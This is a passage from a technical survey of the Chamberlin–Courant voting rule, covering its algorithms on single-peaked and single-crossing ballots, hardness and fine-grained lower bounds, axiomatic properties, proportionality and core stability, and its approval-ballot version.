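Betzler and colleagues use these blocks in a dynamic program, a method that solves small versions of a problem and uses the stored results to solve larger ones. The program adds committee members from left to right. The calculation below follows the formulation in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* (Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022).

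Suppose y is the rightmost member so far, and z, further right, is added next. Any voter who prefers an earlier member to y has her peak to the left of y, so she ranks z even lower than y and gains nothing. The saving from adding z therefore depends only on y and z, and equals the sum, over all voters who prefer z to y, of the difference between the two rank costs.

| Rightmost member so far | Saving from adding b | Adding c | Adding d | Adding e |
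|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 15 | 24 | 25 | 20 |
| b | | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| c | | | 7 | 8 |
| d | | | | 3 |

For example, adding e after c saves 8 places, because the two voters who rank d first gain one place each and the three who rank e first gain two each.

The method now finds, for each candidate, the cheapest committee of each size that has this candidate as its rightmost member.

1. For one seat, the costs are the candidates' own totals: 36 for a, 24 for b, 20 for c, 24 for d and 36 for e.
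2. For two seats, it tries every possible previous member. If d is rightmost, the cost is 36 − 25 = 11 after a, 24 − 14 = 10 after b, and 20 − 7 = 13 after c. The best is 10, for {b, d}.
3. For three seats, it does the same with the results for two. If e is rightmost, the cost is 21 − 13 = 8 after b, 12 − 8 = 4 after c, and 10 − 3 = 7 after d. The best is 4, for {a, c, e}.

| Rightmost member | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
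|---|---|---|---|
| a | 36 | | |
| b | 24 | 21 (a, b) | |
| c | 20 | 12 (a, c) | 10 (a, b, c) |
| d | 24 | 10 (b, d) | 5 (a, c, d) |
| e | 36 | 11 (b, e) | 4 (a, c, e) |

The smallest number in each column gives the winner: c for one seat, {b, d} for two and {a, c, e} for three. The method finds the best committee of three by adding e to {a, c}, which is not the best committee of two, so it has to store a result for every possible rightmost member and cannot just extend the previous winner.

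The whole calculation takes O(nm²) time, so the number of steps grows at most in proportion to nm². Computing the savings takes most of that time. With 10,000 voters and 100 candidates, nm² is 100 million, whereas an exhaustive search for the best ten-member committee would have to score 17 trillion committees.

Betzler and colleagues prove that finding the winner under Monroe's rule is NP-hard even on single-peaked ballots if voters' costs can be arbitrary whole numbers. They leave the case of Borda scores open.

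### Faster methods

Sornat and colleagues treat a committee of k members as a path from one end of the line of candidates to the other, with exactly k stops on the way. Each step along the path has a weight, and the best committee is the path with the lowest total weight.

Two improvements make the search faster. The first uses a regularity in the savings. If i and i + 1 are neighbours on the line, and so are j and j + 1 further right, then

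saving(i, j) + saving(i + 1, j + 1) ≥ saving(i, j + 1) + saving(i + 1, j).

In the example, adding c after a and d after b saves 24 + 14 = 38, while adding d after a and c after b saves 25 + 11 = 36. As the new member moves right, the best previous member therefore never has to move left, so the method can skip most combinations. The second improvement sorts the voters in advance so the computer can look up a saving without rereading all the ballots.

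Together they reduce the time to O(nm log n + m^(1+o(1))), where the second term grows only slightly faster than m. Reading the ballots already takes about nm steps, so little further speedup is possible. With 10,000 voters and 1,000 candidates, nm² is 10 billion and nm log n is about 130 million.

Both methods require the order of the candidates on the line, which a computer can find from complete rankings in O(nm) time. *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity* (Peters, 2016) gives an integer program that does not require this order. Solvers first allow fractions, which makes the program much easier to solve, and on single-peaked ballots this step already gives a correct solution in whole numbers. If the ballots are not single-peaked, the solver continues and still finds the right committee, but it may take much longer.

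### Voters in a line

One can order the voters instead of the candidates. Ballots are *single-crossing* if the voters can stand in a line such that, for any two candidates x and y, everyone who ranks x above y stands on one side of everyone who ranks y above x. The ballots of the 14 voters above are also single-crossing, in the order of the table. For example, the first nine voters rank c above d and the last five rank d above c.

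On single-crossing ballots, each member represents an unbroken run of voters. If x represented two voters and y represented somebody between them, preferences along the line would switch from x to y and back, which the definition forbids. The best committee can therefore be found by cutting the line of voters into k runs and choosing a candidate for each. For {a, c, e}, the runs contain five, four and five voters.

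In *Proportional Representation under Single-Crossing Preferences Revisited*, Constantinescu and Elkind (2021) find the best committee in m × n^(1+o(1)) time. They also search for a shortest route, with voters as the stops. Sornat and colleagues expect their method to be faster when ballots are both single-peaked and single-crossing, partly because the order of the candidates is easier to find than the order of the voters.

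Neither condition implies the other. The ballots x y z, x z y and z y x are single-crossing in this order. They are not single-peaked, because each candidate comes last on one ballot, and a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three candidates last. The ballots b c a d, b c d a, c b a d and c b d a are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, d. They are not single-crossing, because they contain all four combinations of preferences between b and c and between a and d. A single-crossing order allows at most three, since each pair can switch only once.

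### Ballots that almost fit

A few new politicians may keep the ballots from being single-peaked because voters do not yet agree on where they stand. Suppose the ballots become single-peaked once d such candidates are removed. Sornat and colleagues describe a method, first published by Misra, Sonar and Vaidyanathan, that tries electing every subset of the d newcomers. For each subset, it removes the other newcomers from the ballots and fills the remaining seats from the established candidates. If a voter's cost for an established candidate exceeds her cost for her favourite elected newcomer, the method lowers it to that level. The new costs are still single-peaked, apart from ties, so the usual method can choose the remaining members. Ten newcomers require at most 1,024 runs.

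A few unusual voters are harder to deal with. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* reports a method for ballots that become single-peaked once some voters are removed, but the exponent of the input size in its running time grows with the number of voters removed.

The problem also becomes harder when the line is replaced with a tree, a network that branches but has no loops. Polynomial-time methods exist for trees with few end points or few branching points, but Sornat and colleagues cite a proof that finding the winning committee is NP-hard on trees in general, even with Borda scores.

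### The worst-off voter in one and two dimensions

The egalitarian variant, which seeks the best committee for the worst-off voter, is even easier to solve on a line. Each voter's top r candidates are neighbours on the line and so form a stretch. To test whether every voter can have one of her top r candidates, one needs the smallest set of candidates that includes at least one from each stretch. To build this set, one repeatedly takes the stretch that ends furthest left among those with no elected candidate, and elects the candidate at its right-hand end.

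In the example with r = 2, the first stretch to end is {a, b}, so b wins a seat and serves the first seven voters. The next is {c, d}, so d wins a seat and serves the rest. Two seats are enough to give every voter a first or second choice. Betzler and colleagues solve this variant in O(nm) time.

The advantage disappears in two dimensions. In *Multiwinner Elections under Minimax Chamberlin-Courant Rule in Euclidean Space*, Sonar, Suri and Xue place voters and candidates in a plane and have each voter rank the candidates by distance. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some committee gives every voter one of her four nearest candidates.

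Their proof translates a planar version of 3-SAT into an election. They draw the formula as a network of lines and place groups of four candidates along them, with a voter at each candidate's position. There are just enough seats to elect one candidate from each group. In the group for a variable, electing a candidate above the horizontal axis stands for "true" and electing one below it for "false", and the spacing of the groups carries this choice along the lines. At each condition of the formula, three lines end near a voter. Her four nearest candidates are the one at her own position, for whom no seat is left, and the three at the ends of the lines. One of these four is elected only if at least one of the three variables meets the condition.

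The best worst position is also hard to approximate. With positions counted from 1, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a worst position within a factor of m^0.99 of the best, unless P = NP. Even this guarantee would be almost worthless, since positions only run from 1 to m. By contrast, a fast method can get within a factor of 2 of the best solution to the k-center problem, which minimises the greatest actual distance instead of the worst rank.

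Sonar and colleagues get better results by changing the standard of comparison:

- **The length of the ballot.** In the plane, a fast method can always give every voter a member among her top m/k candidates, up to a constant factor. A voter's nearest candidates lie in a disc around her, and a known geometrical technique selects k candidates so that every disc with enough candidates in it contains a member. Without geometry this is impossible. If every possible ballot occurs, somebody ranks all k members last, so her representative is in position m − k + 1.
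- **Extra seats.** For any ε > 0, a fast method can match the best worst position for k seats if it may fill (1 + ε)k seats. A fixed number of extra seats is not enough.
- **Distance.** Suppose the best committee gives every voter one of her top r candidates. A fast method can then give every voter a member at most three times as far away as her r-th candidate. Doing this with a factor below 2 is NP-hard.

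In three or more dimensions, the first guarantee worsens by a factor of log k, and the second requires a number of seats proportional to k log m.

These results concern the worst-off voter, whereas the Chamberlin–Courant rule minimises the total across all voters. For minimising that total in the plane, Sonar and colleagues mention only a proof of NP-hardness for approval ballots.

### Committees with a small total rank cost

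Researchers also hoped that the problem might be easy when a very good committee exists. Checking for a total rank cost of 0 is easy, and for a small total β there is a method whose time grows like m^β. At most β voters miss their first choice, so at most β members represent anyone who does not rank them first. The method tries every set of up to β candidates for this role. Each of the other members represents only voters who rank that member first, so the method gives the remaining seats to the candidates whose first-choice supporters would gain most. With 100 candidates and β = 10, however, there are trillions of sets to try.

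Betzler and colleagues proved that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable when both k and β are small, but left open whether a small β is enough. Chen and Roy (2022) showed in *Parameterized Intractability for Multi-Winner Election under the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* that it is not, unless FPT = W[1]. FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. W[1] contains FPT and also includes Clique, the problem of deciding whether a network has h points that are all directly connected to one another. Most researchers believe that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable for h, which is equivalent to FPT ≠ W[1].

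Chen and Roy turn the search for a clique into an election. For h = 3, the aim is to find a triangle.

- Each point becomes one voter, who ranks a dummy candidate first and the point's own candidate second.
- Each line becomes six voters, who all rank the line's candidate first. Three of them rank one end point second, and the other three rank the other end point second.
- Further candidates fill the next places on every ballot, so that any voter who gets neither her first nor her second choice can do no better than one of these fillers.

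The committee has three fewer seats than it would need to give every voter her first choice. If the network contains a triangle, the committee can leave out the candidates for its three lines and replace three dummies with the triangle's corners. The 18 voters for these lines then get their second choice, as do the three voters for the corners, for a total rank cost of 21. Three lines that do not form a triangle have at least four end points, so the committee would have to replace at least four dummies, and the total would be at least 22. The network therefore contains a triangle exactly when some committee has a total rank cost of at most 21.

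For general h, the limit is h + h²(h − 1), which does not depend on the size of the network. A fixed-parameter method for small rank costs would therefore give one for Clique. Betzler and colleagues had already proved a similar result for the number of seats.

### Lower bounds after October 2026

To obtain more precise limits than NP-hardness gives, researchers added assumptions about 3-SAT and its relatives. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT with N variables takes at least 2^(cN) steps for some c > 0. The strong version held that, as the clauses of the formula become longer, the time needed comes arbitrarily close to 2^N. The method found in October 2026 refutes both. According to Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, for clauses of any fixed length it takes about

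2^(O(N log log N / √log N))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor, which eventually falls below 2^(cN) for every c > 0.

Three limits in Sornat and colleagues' work relied on these hypotheses. The strong version implied that no exact method could improve on the base 2 in 2ᵐ, so trying every committee would be essentially the best approach when only the number of candidates is limited. It also implied that the base 2 could not be improved in the factor 2^d, where d is the number of newcomers. The ordinary hypothesis implied that no polynomial-time method could handle a number of newcomers that grows even slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of voters or candidates. These arguments no longer support the limits, but the limits may still hold because, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

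| Limit | Assumption | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method finds the best committee in every election | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No fast method keeps rank cost within a constant factor | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No fast method does substantially better than a random committee in every election | ZPP ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| A small total rank cost does not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unchanged |
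| No method improves on the base in 2ᵐ | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | Support lost |
| No method improves on the base in 2^d | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | Support lost |
| No polynomial-time method handles more than logarithmically many newcomers | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Support lost |
| No method improves on the base in 2ⁿ, for n voters | Set Cover Conjecture | Depends on that separate conjecture |

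The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes one argument for assuming that FPT ≠ W[1]. Betzler and colleagues explain that FPT = W[1] would make the hypothesis false, so if the hypothesis had been true, the classes would have to differ. The converse does not follow, so the refutation leaves open whether they are equal.

The new method does not make election software any faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits into a computer's memory.

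## 2014 onwards: Properties the rule keeps and breaks

Using any of these methods assumes that the rule chooses the right committee. Social choice theorists examine that assumption by checking a rule against axioms, as Chamberlin and Courant did with four that the ordinary Borda rule also satisfies. In *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015), Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues compared ten rules on a longer list of axioms, many of them specific to committees. They do not present these as requirements, because a property essential for a shortlist can be harmful in a parliament.

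### Scoring a committee by its positions

Elkind and colleagues place the rule in a family they call committee scoring rules. The k members of a committee occupy positions i₁ < i₂ < … < iₖ on each ballot. A committee scoring rule converts these positions into points, adds up the points from all ballots and elects the committee with the highest total. The only condition is that better positions never earn fewer points.

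| Rule | Points from one ballot |
|---|---|
| k-Borda | (m − i₁) + … + (m − iₖ) |
| Bloc | The number of members in the top k positions |
| Single non-transferable vote | 1 if i₁ = 1, otherwise 0 |
| Top-t coverage | 1 if i₁ ≤ t, otherwise 0 |
| Chamberlin–Courant rule | m − i₁ |

The last three rules use only i₁, the position of the voter's representative, and differ in how many points they give each position. The single non-transferable vote gives a point only for a first choice, so it elects the k candidates with the most first choices. Puerto Rico uses a variant of it.

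If each of the top t positions earns one point, the rule elects the committee that gives the most voters one of their top t candidates. This is the maximum coverage problem, where each candidate covers the voters who rank it in their top t. As in Kacprzyk and Nurmi's count by levels, total Borda satisfaction is the sum of these counts for t from 1 to m − 1, so Borda scoring is a compromise between all the cut-offs.

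The three kinds of scores can lead to different committees. Suppose four voters fill two seats from five candidates:

- Two voters rank c a b d e.
- One voter ranks a d e b c.
- One voter ranks b e d a c.

| Committee | Voters with their first choice | Voters with one of their top two | Total rank cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| a, c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b, c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| c, d | 2 | 3 | 3 |
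| c, e | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| a, e | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Any other | 0 or 1 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 8 |

The single non-transferable vote elects {a, c} or {b, c}, although either committee leaves one voter with her fourth choice. Top-two coverage produces a tie between {a, b} and {a, e}. The Chamberlin–Courant rule elects {a, b}, which gives two voters their first choice and two their second.

### Merging districts and moving candidates up

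Suppose two districts vote on the same candidates, and at least one committee wins in both. *Consistency* requires the committees that win in both districts to be exactly the ones that win when officials count all the ballots together. The Chamberlin–Courant rule satisfies this because a committee's total in the combined election is the sum of its totals in the two districts. A committee with the highest total in each district also has the highest sum, and any other committee with that sum must also have the highest total in each district.

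The same proof works for every committee scoring rule. Of the ten rules that Elkind and colleagues compare, only the four committee scoring rules are consistent. The Monroe rule is not, as an example with two seats shows:

- In the first district, three voters rank a c d e b and one ranks b e c d a.
- In the second, two voters rank a b c d e, one ranks c d b e a and one ranks b c d e a.

The Monroe rule elects {a, c} in both districts, with rank costs of 3 and 1. After the districts merge, {a, c} has a rank cost of 4, but {a, b} has a rank cost of 3. In the first district alone, electing {a, b} would make b represent a voter who ranks b last. After the merger, b can represent someone from the second district instead.

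*Homogeneity* requires that copying every ballot the same number of times leaves the result unchanged. It follows from consistency, since copying the ballots is like merging identical districts. The Monroe rule can violate it when the number of voters is not a multiple of k, because copying the ballots changes how the constituency sizes are rounded.

*Candidate monotonicity* requires that a member of a winning committee who moves up one place on one ballot still belongs to at least one winning committee. The Chamberlin–Courant rule satisfies this because the move never lowers the satisfaction of committees that include this member and never raises that of the others. The original committee therefore still scores at least as well as any committee without her.

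*Non-crossing monotonicity* requires more. If the member moves up past somebody outside the committee, the whole committee should still win. Elkind and colleagues show that the Chamberlin–Courant rule violates this, using six voters, ten candidates and two seats. The ballots begin as follows:

- v1: a x₁ c b
- v2: a x₂ d b
- v3: b x₃ a c
- v4: b x₄ d c
- v5: c x₅ a b
- v6: c x₆ d b

The committees {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} tie with a rank cost of 5 each. Suppose v1 moves c up one place, past x₁. The rank cost of {a, c} stays at 5, because a represents v1 in that committee, but the rank cost of {b, c} falls to 4. This makes {b, c} the only winner, so a can no longer be elected, although v1 still ranks a first and no other ballot has changed. This can't happen under k-Borda, because the extra point for c raises the score of every committee that includes c by the same amount.

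This is odd, but it follows from judging each member by what they add to the rest of the committee. If c becomes a better substitute for a on some ballots, a adds less to a committee that already includes c.

### When voters agree

A *consensus committee* is a set of k candidates such that every voter ranks one of them first, and each is the first choice of the same number of voters, up to rounding. The consensus committee axiom requires such a committee to be the only winner. The Chamberlin–Courant rule satisfies this axiom because a consensus committee has a rank cost of 0. Any other committee leaves out at least one of the k candidates, and every voter who ranks that candidate first adds at least 1 to the cost.

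Elkind and colleagues regard this property as fundamental for representation and call the greedy rule's violation of it a major deficiency. In the four-voter election used to introduce the rule, {a, b} is a consensus committee, but the greedy rule picks c first. It elects c partly because of support from voters whom c will not represent once the committee is complete.

*Unanimity* covers the case in which all voters rank the same k candidates on top, in any order. The weak version requires that these k candidates form one of the winning committees, and the strong version requires that they form the only one. The Chamberlin–Courant rule satisfies only the weak version. If every ballot reads a b c d and there are two seats, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} all get the best possible score, because each contains every voter's first choice. So b and d tie for the second seat, although every voter ranks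 b second and d last.

Breaking ties in favor of the committee whose members have the highest combined Borda score fixes this. The unanimous committee then always wins outright, because its members fill the top k places on every ballot.

*Fixed majority* is the most demanding of these axioms. If more than half of the voters rank the same k candidates above all others, those k must be the only winning committee. Bloc is the only one of the ten rules that satisfies this. Under Bloc, each of the k candidates gets a point from more than half of the voters, and every other candidate gets one from fewer than half.

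With a single seat, this failure of the Chamberlin–Courant rule comes from Borda scoring. If three voters rank a b c and two rank b c a, b wins by 7 points to 6, although a majority ranks a first. With more seats, the failure is intentional. In the election with a 220/780 split, the axiom requires both seats to go to b and c, the outcome Chamberlin and Courant designed their rule to prevent.

### Adding a seat

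The rule also violates committee monotonicity, as the four-voter election showed when c lost its seat. Elkind and colleagues prove that a rule is committee monotone exactly when it could first rank all the candidates and then elect the top k. The ranking is the order in which candidates join the committee as k grows, so for a fixed set of ballots it is the same for every k.

They consider this right for choosing the finalists of a competition and wrong for choosing representatives. Their argument goes back to the economist Duncan Black. In a society divided between left and right, the natural choice for a single seat is a centrist. For two seats, a moderate from each side represents the voters better than the centrist and one other person, because the side opposite that person would have no representative. In the previous section's example of 14 voters with single-peaked ballots, the central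 candidate c likewise wins a single seat but not one of two.

In *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) argue that committee monotonicity still matters when the goal is representation, because the number of seats is often not known in advance. A lecturer might let students choose six course topics by vote, then want to add a seventh if the class moves quickly. A travel website that shows ten hotels should not withdraw any of them when the user asks for ten more.

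Both sides are right about their own examples. If a law fixes the size of a parliament before the election, the committee that would have won with one seat fewer is only hypothetical, so nobody loses a seat. But if places are filled over time, a rule that replaces earlier choices is unusable, however good each committee is. The greedy rule is then the natural substitute, although it sometimes misses a consensus committee.

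### A popular candidate without a seat

The most serious objection concerns proportionality. If 100 voters elect ten members, a group of ten voters seems entitled to one of them. Elkind and colleagues base an axiom on this idea, the solid coalitions property. It requires that when n voters elect k members, every winning committee include any candidate whom at least n/k voters rank first.

The election with five candidates proves that the Chamberlin–Courant rule violates this property. There are four voters and two seats, so n/k is 2, and exactly two voters rank c first. But {a, b} has a rank cost of 2, and every committee that includes c costs 3. Electing c reduces the first two voters' costs to 0, but the other member then has to serve the last two voters. They share no candidate near the top of their ballots, so their costs add up to 3 whoever that member is. The rule instead elects a,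 who is the second choice of c's supporters and the third voter's first choice. This leaves a seat for b, the fourth voter's first choice.

Elkind and colleagues use a larger example, with nine voters, seven candidates and three seats, that also works against the Monroe rule. Two voters rank a first, two rank b first and two rank c first, and all six rank d third. The other three voters rank d first, and each ranks a different one of a, b and c second. The committee {a, b, c} has a total misrepresentation of 3 and can be split into equal constituencies of three voters per member. Any committee with d has a total of at least 4, so d gets no seat despite being the first choice of a third of the voters.

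They consider the property desirable but not crucial, since somebody other than a voter's first choice may represent her well. In both examples, the disappointed voters get their second choice.

The axiom is the simplest case of a condition on solid coalitions that Dummett proposed in 1984. In the version that Aziz and colleagues use, *proportionality for solid coalitions*, a solid coalition of more than ℓ × n/(k + 1) voters must get at least ℓ committee members from the set of candidates it ranks on top, or the whole set if it has fewer than ℓ candidates. With two seats, a solid coalition of more than two thirds of the voters is entitled to both, so {a, b} fails the condition in the 220/780 election.

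### From proportional to diverse

Researchers came to associate the Chamberlin–Courant rule with diversity rather than proportional representation. Papers from 2008 and 2013 on computing it had "proportional representation" or "fully proportional representation" in their titles, and in 2015 Elkind and colleagues still wrote that it explicitly aims at proportional representation. In *Between Proportionality and Diversity* (2018), Faliszewski and Talmon placed it at the diversity end and the Monroe rule at the proportionality end. In 2021, Munagala and colleagues introduced the Chamberlin–Courant rule as a classic rule for diverse representation.

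The new label is accurate. The rule gives a minority a seat when doing so gives enough voters a better representative, whether or not the group is large enough to deserve one. It does not give a large group a second seat if one committee member already satisfies everyone in the group.

Chamberlin and Courant would rely on the members' weights for proportionality. In the election with five candidates, the weights give candidate a three votes and candidate b one. But weights can't make up for the absence of a candidate such as c from the committee. Two of a's three voters rank c first and the third ranks c last, so when a and c disagree, a's three votes may misrepresent what those voters want.

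The table compares the rule with four others, following Elkind and colleagues' verdicts.

| Property | Chamberlin–Courant | Greedy rule | Monroe | k-Borda | Single non-transferable vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Homogeneity | Yes | Yes | If k divides n | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate monotonicity | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-crossing monotonicity | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
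| Consensus committee | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unanimity | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Fixed majority | No | No | No | No | No |
| Committee monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A seat for anyone with n/k first choices | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Counting the axioms a rule satisfies is a poor way to choose one. The single non-transferable vote satisfies the most among the rules compared, but it counts only first choices. If a large group splits its first choices among many similar candidates, those candidates can all lose to others who are liked by hardly anyone beyond the voters who rank them first.

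### Proportional committees that can grow

Dummett's full condition is harder to satisfy. The single transferable vote, which Ireland and Australia use, is the best-known rule that satisfies it. It elects candidates whose first choices reach a quota, transfers their surplus votes to the next candidates on those ballots, and eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices whenever nobody reaches the quota. But it is not committee monotone, and neither were the other rules known to satisfy the condition.

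Aziz and colleagues found the first rules that are both. One starts with all m candidates and uses the single transferable vote to elect m − 1 of them. It then deletes the loser from every ballot, elects m − 2 of the rest, and continues down to one, so each committee contains the next smaller one.

The committees also remain proportional. Suppose a solid coalition is large enough to deserve ℓ members of a committee of size k. It was also large enough to deserve ℓ members when there were k + 1 seats, because each seat required fewer voters. So ℓ of its candidates, or all of them if it has fewer than ℓ, remain at this step. They are still at the top of the coalition's shortened ballots, so the single transferable vote must elect them again. The argument works for any rule that satisfies Dummett's condition.

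Aziz and colleagues find such rules somewhat unnatural and propose another, the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which adds members one at a time. It compares solid coalitions by the number

(voters in the coalition) / (members already elected from its candidates + 1),

and gives the next seat to a candidate from an underrepresented coalition, narrowing the choice down if several candidates qualify. In the 220/780 election, b gets the first seat. The 780 voters who rank b and c above a then have a value of 780/2 = 390, compared with 220 for a's supporters, so c gets the second.

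In the four-voter election, Dummett's condition requires electing {a, b} when there are two seats. A committee-monotone rule that satisfies the condition must therefore elect a or b when there is one seat, even though c has the highest Borda total. Justified representation is a fairness condition for approval ballots, and Aziz and colleagues also prove that no committee-monotone rule can satisfy a version of it adapted to rankings.

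### Objections that favour the same candidate

Solid coalitions protect only voters who rank the same candidates at the top. The *core*, a concept from cooperative game theory, covers any group of voters who share an objection to the elected committee. Every n/k voters are entitled to one seat, so a group of j × n/k voters could claim a committee of j members. The elected committee is in the core, or *stable*, if no group can claim a committee that all the group's voters prefer to the elected one.

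When each voter judges a committee by her favourite member, stability can be checked one candidate at a time. If j × n/k voters prefer another committee of j members, at least one of those j members must be the favourite of n/k or more of these voters. A committee is therefore stable exactly when, for each candidate outside it, fewer than n/k voters rank that candidate above every committee member.

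Chamberlin and Courant count each such preference for an outside candidate as an objection. Their rule minimises the total number of objections, whereas stability limits how many can be in favour of the same candidate.

In the election with five candidates, the rule chooses {a, b}, which receives only two objections. Both favour c, and two voters are enough to claim a seat, so {a, b} is not stable. The committee {a, c} receives three objections, but it is stable because they all come from the last voter, one each in favour of b, d and e.

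Munagala and colleagues study an approximate version. A committee is α-stable if fewer than α × n/k voters prefer any one outside candidate to all its members. They prove that such a committee cannot be too bad by the Chamberlin–Courant measure. There are m − k outside candidates, each favoured by fewer than α × n/k objections, so the average rank cost per voter is less than

α(m − k)/k.

The average for a random committee is (m − k)/(k + 1). A stable committee (α = 1) of ten members can therefore exceed this average by at most 10%.

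The reverse is false. The rule's own winner can be far from stable, which Munagala and colleagues show with an election in which two candidates, x and y, have special positions:

- A third of the voters rank x first and y second.
- A third rank y first and x last.
- A third rank y second to last and x last.

The other candidates fill the remaining places in every possible order, equally often. With 101 candidates and ten seats, the rule elects y and nine of the others. Candidate y represents the first two thirds of the voters; the first third rank y second, and the next third rank y first. The nine others represent the last third, and on average each of these voters ranks their representative 9 places below their first choice. The average across all voters is 3.33 places. Replacing one of the nine with x would give the first third a representative they rank one place higher, but it would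 raise the last third's average to 10.1 and the overall average to 3.37.

So x gets no seat, although a third of the voters rank x first and a tenth would be enough to earn a seat. The last third of the voters has nine of the ten seats. The longer the ballot, the more a small group can gain from an extra committee member. With 2,001 candidates and groups of 90%, 5% and 5%, the rule leaves out a candidate whom 90% of the voters rank first.

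Munagala and colleagues prove that no fixed α is large enough to cover all elections of this kind, and that the greedy rule and the Banzhaf rule have the same problem. In the rule's defence, x's supporters all get their second choice out of 101 candidates, so each would gain only one place by getting x. The core doesn't reflect this because it counts how many voters object, not how much they would gain.

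### How stable a committee can be

With rankings, there may be no stable committee. Suppose six voters elect three candidates, so any two voters can claim a seat. Three voters have a b c, b c a and c a b at the top of their rankings, and the other three have d e f, e f d and f d e. One of these groups gets at most one seat. If it is the first group and the seat goes to a, two of its voters rank c above a and can claim a seat for c. The same problem arises if the seat goes to b or c, if the group gets no seat, or if it is the second group that gets at most one.

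Researchers therefore look for the smallest α for which an α-stable committee always exists. In 2021 Munagala and colleagues cited a value of 16 from work published in 2020. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) lowered it to 9.82, and *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reports a later value of 5.03. The best value is now about 4.91. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) sketches a proof of it using Song and colleagues' ideas.

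The proof uses a lottery over the candidates to choose committee members. A candidate is called high on a ballot if the probability that the voter prefers that candidate to one drawn from the lottery is greater than t. For any t between 0 and 1, there is a lottery under which no candidate is high on more than a fraction 1 − t of the ballots.

Now draw k members. Each draw has a chance of at most t of landing in the bottom part of a given ballot, where t is the part's total probability in the lottery. All k draws land there with a chance of at most tᵏ, so some committee misses the upper part of at most a share tᵏ of the ballots. A voter who prefers an outside candidate to the whole committee either has one of these ballots or ranks that candidate high. The share of such voters is therefore at most

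1 − t + tᵏ.

With the best choice of t, the bound is 46.5% for five members and 30.3% for ten, so five members are always enough to ensure that no majority prefers the same outsider to all of them. For large committees, it is better to draw only some of the members at first and then choose the rest for the voters the first draws missed, which gives the bound of 4.91/k.

For 100 seats, the bound guarantees a committee such that fewer than 4.91% of voters prefer any one outsider to all its members, whereas exact stability would require fewer than 1%. According to *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026), in some elections every committee faces an outsider whom nearly 2/(k + 1) of the voters prefer to all its members, or about 2% for 100 seats. Researchers conjecture, but have not proved in general, that the share never has to be higher. Zilberstein and colleagues confirmed the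 conjecture by computer for all elections with at most eight candidates, whatever the number of voters, and proved it for committees that include at least eight ninths of the candidates.

Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that a committee in the core always exists for approval ballots, and they gave a polynomial-time method for finding one.

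## Approval ballots and rankings compared

The Chamberlin–Courant rule also works with approval ballots, on which each voter marks the candidates she finds acceptable without ranking them. Approval Chamberlin–Courant elects the committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve of. It requires much less information than the original rule and gives minorities a firmer guarantee of representation, but it often leaves good and mediocre committees tied.

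### Thiele's weak method

The approval version is almost ninety years older than the ranking version. The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele described it in 1895 as one of a family of rules. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016) explains that under these rules a voter's satisfaction is f(j) when j of her approved candidates are elected, and the committee with the largest total satisfaction wins. One can write f as a sum of weights, one for each approved committee member.

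| Rule | Weight of the first, second and third approved member | Satisfaction with three approved members |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Proportional approval voting | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 1.83 |
| Approval Chamberlin–Courant | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Thiele called the last of these the "weak" method and argued that the right weights depend on the purpose of the election. Lackner and Skowron (2020) note in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* that Chamberlin and Courant later introduced the same rule independently.

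Tenow objected that Thiele seemed to judge the methods by their results and then choose a measure of "satisfaction" that produced those results. The objection is fair because an approval ballot doesn't show how much a second approved member is worth to the voter, just as a ranking doesn't show how strongly the voter prefers one candidate to the next. Sometimes the committee's purpose determines how much a second member is worth. Lackner and Skowron (2017) point out in *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* that people want a hospital near their home but care much less about having two, and the weights 1, 0, 0 describe that preference well.

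### What a single threshold leaves out

The approval version is the maximum coverage problem, in which each candidate covers the voters who approve of that candidate. It is also a k-median problem in which a voter is at distance 0 from the candidates she approves of and at distance 1 from all others. The total distance is then the number of voters who approve of no committee member. *Monotonicity axioms in approval-based multi-winner voting rules* (Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus, 2019) defines the rule as minimising this number. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the approval version is NP-hard.

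Suppose the four voters in the first example all approve of only their first choice, their top two or their top three. The table shows how many voters each committee covers in each case.

| Committee | First choice only | Top two | Top three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| a, c | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| b, c | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| a, d | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| b, d | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
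| c, d | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If each voter approves of only her first choice, {a, b} wins alone. If each approves of her top two, four committees tie. One of them is {c, d}, which gives every voter her second choice and includes d, whom nobody approves of. If each approves of her top three, all six committees tie.

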